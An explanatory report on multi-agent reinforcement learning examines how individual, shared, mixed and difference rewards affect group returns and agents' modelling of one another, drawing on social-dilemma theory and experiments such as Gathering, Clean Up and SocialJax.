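# Individual reward, cooperation and the modelling of other agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

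## Individual reward, shared reward and agent modelling: the basic terms

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect the others. Researchers have applied it to board games, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated trading. Whoever trains the agents must decide what to reward. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) give the example of a warehouse with a hundred robots, where each robot could earn a reward for the orders it completes, or all of them could earn one whenever any robot completes an order. This choice raises the questions of whether rewarding each agent only for its own results makes the group perform worse, and whether it leaves the agents less able to predict and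 adapt to one another.

### Reinforcement learning and the Markov game

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with better consequences become more likely, without being told which actions are right. The goal is to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual discounted form, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.90, and a reward a hundred steps away by about 0.37.

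For several agents the standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which goes back to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as a replacement for the single-agent model, in which any other agent can only be a fixed part of the environment. A Markov game consists of:

- a set of agents and a set of states;
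- a set of actions for each agent, from which all agents choose at the same time, so that their choices together form a joint action;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function for each agent, which also depends on the state and the joint action.

Each agent i then has its own discounted return, the sum of γᵗrᵢ,ₜ over the time steps t. The model does not restrict how the reward functions relate to one another, so they may be identical, opposed, or anything in between. In many environments each agent also sees only part of the state, so its policy has to work from a history of observations, which is one reason memory comes up so often in this field.

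### Individual, shared and mixed reward

Two agents, A and B, pick apples in an orchard. Each apple gives a payoff of 1 to the agent that picks it. In one episode, A picks three apples and B picks one. Leaving discounting aside, the designer could turn these payoffs into a training signal in several ways.

| Training signal | A receives | B receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual reward: own payoff only | 3 | 1 |
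| Shared reward, paid as the total | 4 | 4 |
| Shared reward, paid as the average | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed reward: ¾ own payoff, ¼ the other's | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The group return is 4 in every row because it is the sum of the agents' payoffs before anyone alters the training signal. Comparisons between reward schemes have to use this sum, because adding up the training signals would make the shared total look twice as good as individual reward even though the agents had picked the same apples.

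Individual and shared rewards encourage different behaviour. Suppose another apple hangs beside B, and A can get there first by running. With individual reward, running earns A a point that B would otherwise have earned, so the group gains nothing. With shared reward, A has no reason to run. However, if A picks three apples while B wanders about, B still receives the full team reward, and B's learning algorithm has no direct way to detect that the wandering did not earn it. Working out whose actions caused a reward is called the credit assignment problem. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) states that individual rewards are easier to learn from but create games with many stable outcomes that are poor for the group.

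Agents with individual rewards can still cooperate. In the apple-collecting game that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book, a robot cannot collect some apples alone, so two must stand beside the apple and collect it together. In the version with individual reward, both robots receive a reward for that apple, so each has a selfish reason to help.

### Independent learning and the shifting environment

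The simplest way to train a group of agents is to give each one its own copy of a single-agent algorithm and let it learn from its own observations, actions and rewards. Such an agent is called an independent learner. It treats the other agents' behaviour as part of its environment.

The trouble is that this weather learns. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and π₋ᵢ for the probabilities that their policies give to those actions. From agent i's side, the chance of reaching state s′ after action aᵢ in state s is

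Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. The true transition function T stays fixed. The policies π₋ᵢ change with every update the other agents make, and so Tᵢ changes too. The same holds for agent i's expected reward. In the orchard, A may learn that the left-hand tree pays well because B usually goes right. When B's policy shifts towards the left, A's estimate is out of date, and by the time A has moved to the right-hand tree B may be on the way back. The term for this is non-stationarity.

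Proofs that single-agent algorithms converge assume a stationary environment, so they no longer apply. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in a survey also titled *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that independent learners may fail to converge except in some special settings, but often perform acceptably in practice. Albrecht and colleagues give a small example of such success, in which two independent learners with individual reward found the best joint policy for a grid with one light apple and one that needed both agents.

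Independent learning concerns the information an algorithm uses, and individual reward concerns the quantity it maximises, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing. Independent learners can receive a shared reward, and an agent with individual reward can make detailed predictions about its neighbours. An experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change affected the results.

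### Cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive tasks

Du and colleagues sort multi-agent tasks by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative task all agents have the same reward. In a competitive task the rewards sum to zero, as in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive task the agents' individual rewards partly agree and partly conflict. The orchard is a mixed-motive task because A and B compete for the light apples but need each other for the heavy ones.

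Training agents on a shared reward makes a mixed-motive task cooperative from the learners' point of view. In a zero-sum task, the group return is always zero, so no reward scheme can help or harm the group. Zero-sum tasks are still relevant to agent modelling, and much of the evidence on it comes from competitive games.

The best-known mixed-motive task is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The conventional payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

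| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. If each player instead received the sum of both rewards, cooperating would always give a higher reward (6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, 5 instead of 2 if the other defects), and there would be no dilemma.

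### Agent modelling

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next action, goal, beliefs or broad type of behaviour. Agent modelling covers both forming and using such predictions. Many papers write "opponent modelling" even when the other agent is a teammate, a usage carried over from early work on chess and similar games.

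An explicit model is a separate component that makes predictions about another agent. The oldest example is fictitious play, from 1951. A player counts how often the other has made each move, treats the frequencies as the other's policy, and plays the best reply to it. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock six times, paper three times and scissors once, the model assigns those moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, paper has an expected payoff of 0.5, and the other two moves lose on average. Current systems often replace the counting with a neural network that learns to predict the other agent.

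An implicit model has no such component. Information about the other agent is stored in the same memory as everything else the network carries from step to step. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents with this kind of memory to cook soup alongside partners of varying skill, using only a shared reward. They could recover a partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal state. Explicit models are easier to inspect, as Albrecht and Stone observe, and different planning methods can reuse them. Implicit models may combine prediction and decision-making more naturally, but researchers have to search the network's internal state to find them.

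An agent that has a model of another agent may still not act on it. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers test language models for theory of mind, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had several models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 predicted that move correctly about 97% of the time, but its own moves earned almost a full point per round less than the best reply would have, roughly the same as choosing at random. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt "functional" theory of mind. Llama 2 is an old model, but the gap between the two abilities has not closed with scale. On the hard set of *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of coordination tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45% on questions about other agents' beliefs, and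 none could complete the tasks reliably.

An agent can play well without having a model of the other agents. If it trains for long enough against an opponent that always plays rock, it will settle on playing paper, and it can do this without representing the opponent internally. A convincing test for such a model has to change the opponent or partner and check whether the agent adapts.

### Two claims

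There are two claims against individual reward, and neither implies the other. The first is that when each agent maximises its own payoff, the group return is lower than it would be with shared or mixed reward. The second is that individual reward weakens agent modelling, so that agents become worse at predicting the others or at adapting to them.

An example from Albrecht and colleagues shows how individual reward can give an agent a strong incentive to model its partner and still harm the group. An agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner of unknown type. The partner either always cooperates, or cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for good (a strategy known as Grim). With the payoffs above, defecting throughout earns the agent 50 points against the unconditional cooperator and 14 against Grim. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the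 last earns 32 against either. The agent therefore does best to defect from the start if it thinks the chance of an unconditional cooperator is above one half, and to wait until the final round if it thinks the chance is below one half. A wrong guess about the partner's type loses it 18 points. If the agent correctly identifies an unconditional cooperator, it can exploit that partner by defecting throughout, but the pair then earns a total of 50 points, compared with 60 if both always cooperate.

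Individual reward can also produce weaker models of other agents than shared reward does, without reducing the group's harvest. If the two apple pickers worked on opposite banks of a stream, each with its own trees, nothing B did would affect A's return under individual reward, so training would give A no reason to keep track of B. Under shared reward, B's apples would count towards A's return, so A's network would have at least some use for information about B. The group would pick just as many apples either way. Shared reward does not guarantee good models either. In the soup experiments of Mon-Williams and colleagues, every agent had a shared reward, but an agent's memory held much less information about its partner when the agent could not influence which job the partner did. This suggests that the incentive to model depends heavily on whether knowing about the partner would change what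 the agent ought to do.

The evidence on the two claims comes from mathematical theory, experiments that vary the reward, tests of what trained agents represent about one another, and trials of remedies such as new learning rules, communication and payments between agents. Experiments with language models and observations of learning systems in use are closer to practice, but it is harder to tell from the observations what caused a result.

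## Theory: when maximising individual reward harms the group

A player who knows the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma can see that defecting always earns more than cooperating. A learning agent starts without this knowledge and changes its behaviour in small steps towards higher reward, so a theory of learning must predict where those steps lead.

### Learning in the prisoner's dilemma

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2, independently, with probability q. Agent 1 receives 3 with probability pq, 0 with probability p(1 − q), 5 with probability (1 − p)q and 1 with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Its expected payoff is

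V₁ = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the expected reward, then shift the policy in the direction that raises that reward. The derivative of V₁ with respect to p is −1 − q, which is negative whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1, if trained on its individual reward, therefore cooperates less after each update until p reaches 0. The same applies to agent 2.

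With shared reward, each agent maximises V₁ + V₂ = 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq. The gradient in p is now 3 − 2q, which is always at least 1, so p rises to 1. The table shows two agents that both start at 0.5 and move by a tenth of the gradient at each update.

| Update | Cooperation under individual reward | Payoff per agent | Cooperation under shared reward | Payoff per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
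| Start | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 | 0.70 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under individual reward, each update would have raised the agent's own payoff if its partner's behaviour had not changed. But V₁ depends more on the partner's behaviour than on agent 1's own. A small drop in the partner's q lowers V₁ by at least three times the drop, while an equal drop in agent 1's p raises V₁ by at most twice the drop. Agent 1's gradient has no term for how its behaviour affects q. Learning rules such as LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) add one by estimating how an agent's behaviour will change its partner's next update.

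The gradient result does not cover every algorithm that maximises individual reward. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the return from each action, called a Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners with no memory of past rounds cooperated a large fraction of the time when the reward for joint cooperation was high enough. Their estimate for cooperation usually stayed above their estimate for defection. When it dropped below that, both switched to defecting, the estimate for defection fell almost immediately, and they went back to cooperating.

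### How much reward the agents must exchange

Agents may not need a fully shared reward to cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, let each of n agents keep a proportion s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then maximises

Uᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ.

At s = 1 this is individual reward. At s = 1/n every agent receives the group's average, which is shared reward.

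For the two agents above, the gradient of U₁ in p is s(−1 − q) + (1 − s)(4 − q), which simplifies to 4 − q − 5s. If s is below 0.6, this is positive for every q, so cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does. At exactly 0.6, an agent is indifferent if its partner is certain to cooperate, and otherwise still does better by cooperating. If s is above 0.8, the gradient is always negative, so both agents defect, as they would without the exchange. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the best choice depends on the partner. At s = 0.7, for example, the gradient is 0.5 − q, so an agent does best to defect if its partner cooperates more than half the time and to cooperate if its partner does so less than half the time. The stable outcomes in this range have one agent cooperating and the other defecting, which gives a group return of 5 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation.

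Willis and colleagues call the largest s that resolves the dilemma its self-interest level. Comparing the gain and loss from defection also gives 0.6. When an agent defects against a cooperator, it gains 2 and its partner loses 3. The agent weights its gain by s and its partner's loss by 1 − s, and 2s equals 3(1 − s) when s is 0.6. In Willis and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, the defector gains 1 and its partner loses 3, so the self-interest level is 0.75.

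Experiments with more agents often use a ratio instead. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) compare the weight on an agent's own reward with the weight on each other agent's reward. With n agents, a ratio of a to b means that each agent keeps a share s = a/(a + b(n − 1)) of its own reward. For two agents, s = 0.6 is a ratio of 3:2. For seven agents, a ratio of 3:1 means that each keeps only a third of its reward.

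The ratio is easier to compare across groups of different sizes. If defecting gains an agent 1 and reduces the others' total reward by 3, spread evenly, the critical ratio is 3:1 however many others there are, but the proportion of its reward each agent can keep falls from 0.75 with two agents to 0.6 with three and 0.25 with ten. This proportion need not fall if agents can choose who receives the reward they give away. Willis and colleagues (2023) show that in a three-player game where each player's cooperation helps only one neighbour, everyone can keep 0.75 by giving the rest to the player whose cooperation helps them.

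### Repeated play

So far, neither agent could respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. If they can, defecting in one round may reduce an agent's reward in later rounds, even when each agent is rewarded individually.

This does not help when both players know which round is the last. Nothing they do in that round can affect the future, so both defect. Cooperating in the round before then earns no cooperation in return, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The self-interest level of a finitely repeated game is therefore the same as that of a single round.

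Suppose instead that the game has no known end, with a discount factor γ, which one can also read as the probability of another round. Both players use Grim, so a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who keeps cooperating receives 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects now gets 5, and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

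3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 0.5.

At γ = 0.9, continued cooperation returns 30 and defection returns 14. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. By the folk theorem, infinitely repeated games can have infinitely many equilibria. Repetition therefore adds equilibria with better outcomes, but always defecting remains an equilibrium at any discount factor.

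A more forgiving strategy may not deter defection. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move, and defects otherwise. A player who defects against Pavlov gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the one round of mutual defection that follows. With any discounting, the gain outweighs the loss. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) show that for Pavlov to deter defection, γ must exceed the gain from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, this threshold is 2/2 = 1. If the highest payoff were 4 instead of 5, it would be 0.5.

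### Whether independent learners find cooperation

The equilibrium calculation shows that two agents that already cooperate in this way have no reason to stop, but agents that start with other strategies may never reach this cooperation.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained Q-learners against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. All of them learned to play optimally, which with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 means cooperating in every round if the discount factor γ is at least 2/3. Against another Q-learner, they all struggled, because the partner kept changing and had no built-in policy to encourage cooperation. The agents had individual reward in both cases, so the reward alone does not explain the difficulty.

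*Learned Collusion* (2023) describes one way two Q-learners get stuck in mutual defection. If one agent mostly defects, the other finds that its occasional attempts to cooperate earn less than defecting would have (0 instead of 1 in the payoffs above). More exploration helps the agents leave mutual defection, but it also breaks up cooperation sooner.

Exploration is a particular problem for Grim. Suppose two agents use a version that remembers only the last round and cooperates only if both players cooperated in it, and each agent makes the wrong move 5% of the time. After a round of mutual cooperation, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one agent defects. They then return to mutual cooperation only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, and the chance of that is 0.25% per round. In the long run, both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds.

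In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) simulated agents that never stop exploring, across 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. The Grim strategy almost never appeared. They also derived an approximate formula for the discount factor above which agents should cooperate most of the time. Its predictions of the simulated outcomes scored about 0.9, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives 1.5 even with negligible exploration. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so the formula predicts mostly defection however much the agents value the future.

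Learners do better with payoffs that make Pavlov stable. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners trained by self-play can move from always defecting to Pavlov if their starting estimates are optimistic enough. Repeated mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting until cooperating looks better. Both players then switch in the same round, because they act from the same table of estimates. Separate learners do not share a table, but Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that they can also reach Pavlov. At most 40–50% of random starting points led there when randomness was removed from learning. Restoring it raised the share above 80%, though the agents took on the order of 100,000 rounds or more. They call the conditions for such cooperation "contested", and their results depend on a high discount factor and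 on low rates of learning and exploration.

### Where individual reward does no harm of this kind

If all agents have identical payoffs, individual and shared reward give them the same incentives, so switching between the two cannot help. The same is true of the apple pickers on opposite banks of a stream, because neither affects the other's harvest. In general, there is no conflict if changes that raise an agent's own payoff never lower the group return. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer call such a system "factored" in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011).

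Agents in a factored system can still settle on a poor outcome. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game in which both agents receive the payoff shown in the cell:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plays 1 | 10 | 0 | k |
| A plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A plays 3 | k | 0 | 10 |

Suppose k is −100. Early in training, B moves more or less at random, so actions 1 and 3 each give A an average reward of −30, while action 2 gives about 0.67. The same is true for B, so the two agents almost always settle on action 2 and receive 2 each, when they could have had 10. Neither can then get a higher reward by changing only its own action.

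Modelling the partner made little difference by itself. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with agents that learned a value for every joint action and predicted their partner by fictitious play. These agents learned only slightly faster in a simple coordination game, because combining their predictions with the joint values gave nearly the same values that independent learners found directly. They could use the extra information only when their exploration favoured actions that would give a high payoff if the partner matched them, weighted by how likely the partner was to do so. With this change, the agents reached a payoff of 10 every time in a version with k = −10.

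Some team algorithms give each agent its own value function, built so that the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises. Each agent can then choose its actions separately. But *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a game in which two agents have three actions each and identical payoffs, yet no such functions can represent the team's values.

The heavy apple game is between these games and the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose lifting the apple together earns each agent 3, trying alone earns 0, and picking a light apple earns 1. If agents 1 and 2 try to lift with probabilities p and q, agent 1's gradient with respect to p is 3q − 1 under individual reward and 6q − 1 under shared reward. Agent 1 therefore learns to lift if its partner tries more than a third of the time under individual reward, or more than a sixth under shared reward. Shared reward makes lifting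 together easier to learn, but two agents that rarely try at first will still give up on the heavy apple.

### Difference rewards

Shared reward is aligned with the group return but suffers from the credit assignment problem. Wolpert and Tumer looked for a signal that avoids this problem without losing the alignment. Let G(a) be the group return from joint action a. The difference reward for agent i is

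Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where the second term keeps the other agents' actions as they were and replaces agent i's action with a fixed default cᵢ, such as doing nothing. Agent i's own choice does not affect the second term. If it switches to another action, Dᵢ therefore changes by exactly as much as G does. Wolpert and Tumer named this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

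Suppose the default action in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Agent 1's difference reward for defecting is then 0. If its partner cooperates, agent 1 raises the group return from 5 to 6 by cooperating, so its difference reward is 1. If its partner defects, cooperating raises the return from 2 to 5, so its difference reward is 3. When agent 1 cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the expected difference reward is p(3 − 2q). Its gradient with respect to p is 3 − 2q, the same as for shared reward. In the orchard, an apple that A takes just before B reaches it adds nothing to A's difference reward, because B would have picked it anyway.

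The gain in learning speed can be large. If the contributions of a hundred warehouse robots vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the total is a hundred times that of one robot's contribution. Under shared reward, a robot therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many episodes to measure the effect of its own behaviour equally well. Subtracting the second term removes the other 99 contributions from the robot's reward. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* applies the idea to network routing, where adding a link can slow all traffic if each router picks the route that is fastest for itself. Shared reward would require sending every router the throughput of the whole network at every step, and the routers would probably still fail to learn good routes.

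Calculating a difference reward requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. This is easy to get in a matrix game or a simulator, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists doing it at scale as an open problem. Difference rewards also need not add up to the group return. If two robots lift an apple worth 2 in total and neither could lift it alone, each receives a difference reward of 2. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the group, gives them 1 each. Computing it exactly for a group of n agents takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons per agent, whereas a difference reward takes one. For twenty agents that is 524,288 comparisons each, so practical methods use a sample of the possible orders. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines Shapley-based credit with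 a reward for the overall result to train a planner and the worker agents under it.

### When it pays to model another agent

An agent can follow any of these gradients without representing its partner. To see when a model would help, let θ be the partner's type and Q(a, θ) the return from behaviour a with a partner of that type. An agent that knows the type can choose the best behaviour for each partner. One that does not must choose a single behaviour for all of them. The value of knowing is

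E[maxₐ Q(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[Q(a, θ)],

where E is the average over the partners the agent meets. With one fixed partner this is zero, since the agent can simply memorise the best reply. It is also zero if the same behaviour is best with every partner. Reward creates pressure to model others only when partners vary and the best action depends on who they are.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the partner is either an unconditional cooperator or Grim. If the two types are equally common, knowing the partner's type raises an agent's average return from 32 points to 41. If nine partners in ten are unconditional cooperators, it raises the average by only 1.8 points. With shared reward, knowing the type gives no advantage, because cooperating throughout gives the highest possible group return with both types.

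Shared reward can also create a need to model other agents. Suppose agent A can either pick two apples alone or help agent B. Helping B adds three apples to B's harvest if B is slow and one if B is fast. Under individual reward, A picks its own apples regardless. Under shared reward, A should help B only if B is slow, so it has to find out whether B is slow or fast.

The incentive to model other agents also does not rise steadily with the amount of reward that agents exchange. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, predicting the partner's move has no value when s is above 0.8 or below 0.6, because one action is always best. At s = 0.7, an agent does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's action, and a correct prediction earns it half a point more than choosing the wrong action. In zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, the best move always depends on the opponent's.

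An agent may be unable to predict its partner's behaviour even when the prediction would be valuable. The unconditional cooperator and Grim behave identically until the agent defects, after which Grim never cooperates again. To tell them apart before defecting, the agent would need a clue from an earlier meeting. *Multiagent Learning Paradigms* points out that learning requires some regularity over time, and that agents may either interact with the same partners for long periods or meet a series of random ones briefly. Long contact gives an agent time to relearn its reply when a partner changes. In short encounters it has to recognise the partner quickly, though it may do so without a separate model, by learning directly which action works after each observation.

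### Deep networks

These derivations assume that the agent can adjust each probability or Q-value without changing the others. In a deep network, the same weights produce behaviour in many situations, so an update for one situation can change behaviour in others. The proof by Bertrand and colleagues also depends on the starting Q-values. A designer can set these directly in a table, but they are harder to control in a deep network, where they come from random weights. The proof covers only tables, but deep Q-learners in their experiments reached similar cooperation.

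Exact analysis becomes impractical even in small games. Two agents with two actions each and a memory of one round already have 256 possible pairs of deterministic strategies, and Meylahn and Schäfer describe a complete treatment of the learning process as intractable. Claus and Boutilier proved that their learners reach an equilibrium, but warned that this guarantee may have little practical value in complicated games, because exploration has to decrease over time and each change of strategy then takes longer.

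In a game with long episodes, agents can also cooperate to different degrees, for example by leaving more or fewer apples to regrow. Willis and colleagues (2025) cannot calculate the self-interest level of such a game from a payoff table, so they estimate it by training agents at a series of reward ratios. For agent modelling, we can calculate how much reward an agent gains from knowing its partner's type in a small game, but this does not determine whether gradient training will produce a network that identifies the type, or how much training that would take.

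## Experiments that vary the reward in social dilemmas

If researchers can write down a game's payoffs, they can calculate from theory how much reward the agents must exchange. Nobody can write down the payoffs of a game that lasts a thousand steps, so researchers train groups of agents under different rewards and compare what the groups earn.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In an influential early set of experiments at DeepMind, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners with individual reward on two grid games. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* reports these experiments, which varied the game and the learner but kept the reward scheme fixed.

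In Gathering, two agents collect apples, each of which gives a reward of 1. They can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Removing a rival gives no direct reward, but it leaves the other agent alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removals were long, and seldom if apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, with a bonus if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus or the radius was larger.

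Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that the extra capacity helps agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, which an agent can do while almost ignoring the other. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because an agent must respond to where its partner is. A more capable learner with individual reward may therefore be better or worse for the group.

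Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, valuing the future makes cooperation stable. Agents in Gathering probably defected more because tagging a rival brings reward only later, when the rival is gone. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience defected less in both games, perhaps because they had more practice with the other agent's behaviour, which helps in dodging the beam and joining a hunt.

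### Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Coins

Later experiments mostly use a small set of tasks from Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) rewrote nine such tasks so that agents train at least 50 times faster, which made it practical to repeat the tasks under many rewards. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) gave language models versions of two of these tasks with hidden rules.

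In Clean Up, seven agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they eat from an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river, and no apples grow when it exceeds a certain level. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes an agent away from the orchard, so each agent earns more if the others do it.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In SocialJax, the chance of regrowth is 2.5% with at least three apples nearby, 0.5% with two and 0.1% with one. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch earns a reward of 1, and the whole group loses the patch for the rest of the episode. The Open version has no internal walls. The Closed and Partnership versions put the apples in two rooms, which agents can defend by zapping any agent that enters.

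The game Coins has two agents, each with its own colour. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up a coin of either colour, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they see, about half are the wrong colour, so the group return is about zero.

Researchers check that a task is a social dilemma by drawing a Schelling diagram, which serves the same purpose as a payoff table but works for larger groups. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents that cooperate. One line shows what an additional agent earns by cooperating, and another shows what it earns by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cooperation line rises from 0 to 3 as the partner switches from defecting to cooperating, and the defection line rises from 1 to 5.

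For larger groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) also requires that agents receive more reward when all cooperate than a cooperator receives among defectors. Defecting must bring more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (which the paper calls fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

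No single move in Clean Up counts as cooperating, so whole policies have to represent cooperation and defection. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on shared reward as the cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as the defectors, and mixed them in different proportions. In Clean Up, the motive to defect was greed, because apples need at least three cooperators to grow, and once that many are cleaning, another agent earns more by eating. In Coins and the Harvest tasks, the motive was fear, because an agent did better to cooperate if all the others did, but not if some of them defected.

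The reliability of a Schelling diagram depends on the policies used to draw it. Willis and colleagues (2025) drew one for Commons Harvest using different policies, and in their diagram defecting earned a higher reward than cooperating, however many of the other agents cooperated.

### One learner and nine tasks

The central experiment in SocialJax varies the reward while keeping the learner and the tasks the same. Each agent learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient method. The agents exchange reward by the formula in the theory section, and Guo and colleagues describe each mixture by the ratio of the weight on another agent's reward to the weight on the agent's own. The ratio is 0 for individual reward and 1 for shared reward. At a ratio of 0.5, an apple that another agent eats counts half as much as one the agent eats itself. With seven agents, each then keeps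 a quarter of its own reward and gives an eighth to each of the others.

This report has not yet described four of the nine tasks. In Coop Mining, an agent gets a reward of 1 for mining iron ore alone, and two to four agents who mine gold ore together get 8 each. In Gift Refinement, an agent can consume a token for a reward of 1 or give it to another agent, who receives three tokens instead of one. In Mushrooms, some kinds of mushroom reward the agent that eats them, and others reward all the other agents. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then use the tokens to play the matrix game when they meet.

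The table gives the average group return in each task.

| Task | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
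| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

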